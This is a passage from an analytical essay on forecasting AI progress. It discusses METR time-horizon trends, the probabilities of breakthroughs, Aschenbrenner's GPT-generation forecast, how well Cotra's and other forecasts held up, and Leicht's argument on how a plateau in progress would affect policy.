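| All causes continue | 11-fold | 10-fold | 3.6 months |
| Spending stops growing | 4.5-fold | 4.2-fold | 5.8 months |
| Spending stops growing and efficiency improves half as fast | 2.6-fold | 2.5-fold | 9.1 months |
| AI doubles the pace of efficiency gains | 34-fold | 29-fold | 2.5 months |

In this model, a freeze on spending slows progress but doesn't stop it. Even if efficiency gains also slowed by half, which is plausible because researchers need compute for experiments, the time horizon would grow 2.5-fold a year. Progress would plateau only if new methods also stopped working.

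The model is crude and leaves out the rising price of training data. It also treats the efficiency of methods as an independent cause, although efficiency depends on the number of researchers working on it, their compute and the help they get from AI. Effective compute is also an imperfect guide to the time horizon, as became clear with reasoning models.

AI's own contribution to AI progress is the hardest part to estimate. METR judged that AI was probably behind much of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors, less than a year away. Outsiders can't check the most important step in such a forecast because Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public report.

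Some of AI's contribution also depends on spending that is growing too fast to last. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. If that monthly growth continued for a year, the median researcher would be using almost $800,000 worth a day. Either the price of a given amount of work will fall very quickly or the growth in use will slow.

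Forecasters who model the causes of progress can at least work out why a forecast was wrong. If the time horizon grows more slowly than expected in 2027, and they have tracked spending, efficiency and AI assistance, they can check which of them fell short. Someone who only extended a trend line would see the slowdown but wouldn't know whether it was likely to last.

### How should a forecast allow for breakthroughs?

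A forecast based on the causes of progress, made in early 2024, would probably have left out reasoning models, which sped up progress more than any other development that year. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* points out that such breakthroughs are hard to anticipate. It mentions that continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after release, could speed up progress again.

Forecasters can estimate the probability of a breakthrough even if they can't predict its date. If breakthroughs arrive independently and at a constant average rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one within t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Counting only reasoning models gives one breakthrough in the seven years since 2019, which implies a 25% chance of another within two years. Including the transformer and the Chinchilla scaling law gives three in the nine years since 2017, which raises the chance to 49%.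 These estimates are rough, but neither supports treating the next breakthrough as certain or impossible.

Forecasters can easily count breakthroughs twice. The trend since 2019 already includes the effect of reasoning models, so extending it assumes that similar breakthroughs will happen from time to time. Adding a future breakthrough to that trend therefore makes a forecast too optimistic, unless the breakthrough is larger than past ones or comes after a shorter gap. The trend since 2024 mostly reflects the growth of a single approach. Extending it for many years assumes either that this approach will keep improving for that long or that another will replace it before progress slows.

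Carlini suggests that people who believe language models have a fundamental limit should name in advance something the models will never do, and admit they were wrong if it happens. He once thought that models trained to predict the next word could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. In March 2025 he said that creating new knowledge was perhaps the last limit that might hold. OpenAI's models have since produced answers to open problems in mathematics.

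### Counting in GPT generations

Some forecasts measure future progress by the gap between two well-known models. The most influential is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. Training compute and algorithmic efficiency had each been roughly tripling every year, and developers were removing obstacles that kept models from using their abilities, for example by turning chatbots into agents. He therefore expected another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 by 2027, and thought it strikingly plausible that models could then do the work of an AI researcher.

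His forecast of the size of the jump has held up well. On METR's measure, the time horizon doubled 6.7 times between GPT-2 and GPT-4. It then doubled another 9.4 times, from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to 40 hours, so by late 2026 progress since GPT-4 had exceeded the jump he expected by 2027. The sets of tasks changed between measurements, but this would still be true if the 40-hour figure were four times too high.

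He was less accurate about how the jump would happen. If training compute had tripled every year from GPT-4's level, it would have been about 60 times higher by November 2026. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than five times GPT-4's training compute. Better methods made up the difference, including the kind of change he had described as removing obstacles.

The claim about AI researchers is still open. OpenAI's agents fail at most research tasks that take people more than two hours, and models do badly on the tests of judgment that Newsroom America describes. Both results would have to improve a great deal by the end of 2027 for the claim to hold.

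Counting in generations is a fragile method even when it succeeds. It extends a pattern based on only two steps, and "preschooler to high-school student" can't be measured. How long a generation takes also depends on its definition. If it means a hundredfold increase in training compute, it would take about three years at the rate of growth between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but more than 11 years at the rate for Anthropic's released models since then. If it means the next whole number in a product's name, the timing depends on how the company names its products.

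### How well have forecasters done?

In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's kind of software task would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60% probability that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. The best model measured at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to slightly less than 20 hours for the same date, so she had already allowed for some acceleration.

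Weeks later, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time. In March, Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative and raised her guess to over 100 hours.

METR's figure of about a work week is at the upper end of the range she forecast in January and well below her revised guess. The comparison isn't exact, because METR changed its tasks and the year is not quite over, but the January forecast has held up better than she expected. She had made a very large correction because of an uncertain estimate for one model.

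Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. People remain central to research at OpenAI, so that has not happened, but one outcome isn't enough to judge whether 10% was the right probability.

*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted a score of 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath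 by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

People who study AI's effect on research were surprised too. Ryan Greenblatt's forecast for the year was too low, and METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, according to Mowshowitz.

The *AI 2027* scenario overestimated progress in task length but underestimated it in research. Naam reports that it predicted models would by now complete software tasks that take people months, but METR's latest figure is about a week. Mowshowitz notes that the research speed-up at Anthropic came several months earlier than in the scenario.

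Todd's review is good evidence that most forecasters gave too little weight to rapid progress, but weaker evidence that they will do so again. The forecasts he scored cover the same 18 months, so one unexpected development, such as reinforcement learning working better than people thought, could have made nearly all of them wrong. Their errors should therefore count as closer to one surprise than to dozens of independent ones. Forecasters also learn from their mistakes and may now overcorrect, as Cotra perhaps did in March.

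Over a longer period, AI researchers have made large errors in the other direction. Carlini quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who predicted in the 1970s that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. The record of the last two years is therefore a stronger reason to widen the range of forecasts than to raise it. In March 2025, Carlini's forecasts ranged from AI that outperforms experts at most intellectual work within three to five years to AI that is merely better and cheaper. The fast end looks more likely now than it did then, but little since then justifies ruling out the slower end.

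### What would a plateau do to policy?

A government that expects rapid progress has to consider how voters and legislators would react to a pause. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, argues that plateaus lead to complacency. When there are fewer striking advances, politicians lose interest in regulation, while companies press them to remove safeguards so that growth can resume. People may also take the pause as proof that earlier warnings were false and stop listening to those who gave them.

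The conditions for fast progress may keep improving during a plateau, because computing power gets cheaper whether or not AI advances. A new approach that arrives after the plateau can immediately use far more of it. Leicht asks readers to imagine that language models had been invented when compute was 100 times as cost-effective. If cost-effectiveness grew 1.5-fold a year, a 100-fold gain would take more than 11 years. Over a three-year plateau, compute would become only about 3.4 times as cost-effective, a smaller but still substantial advantage.

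He expects the same to be true of adoption. Early chatbots had serious faults, but few people relied on them. After a plateau, companies and public services would already have AI built into their work, so a new kind of model could spread within months and its faults would do more damage. It might also have different faults from its predecessors, and safety methods designed for the old approach might not work on it.

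Leicht published this in August 2024, weeks before the first reasoning models came out. For more than a year afterwards, many people kept believing that progress had stalled, even though measured progress was speeding up. A perceived plateau may therefore be enough to cause the complacency he describes.

He advises people who campaign for regulation to say openly that progress might pause, so that a pause does not discredit them. He also recommends giving regulators the staff, technical tools and access to companies that they need to follow the field themselves. Rules written for a particular forecast may fail if the forecast is wrong, but a regulator that can measure new models is useful on any of the three paths.
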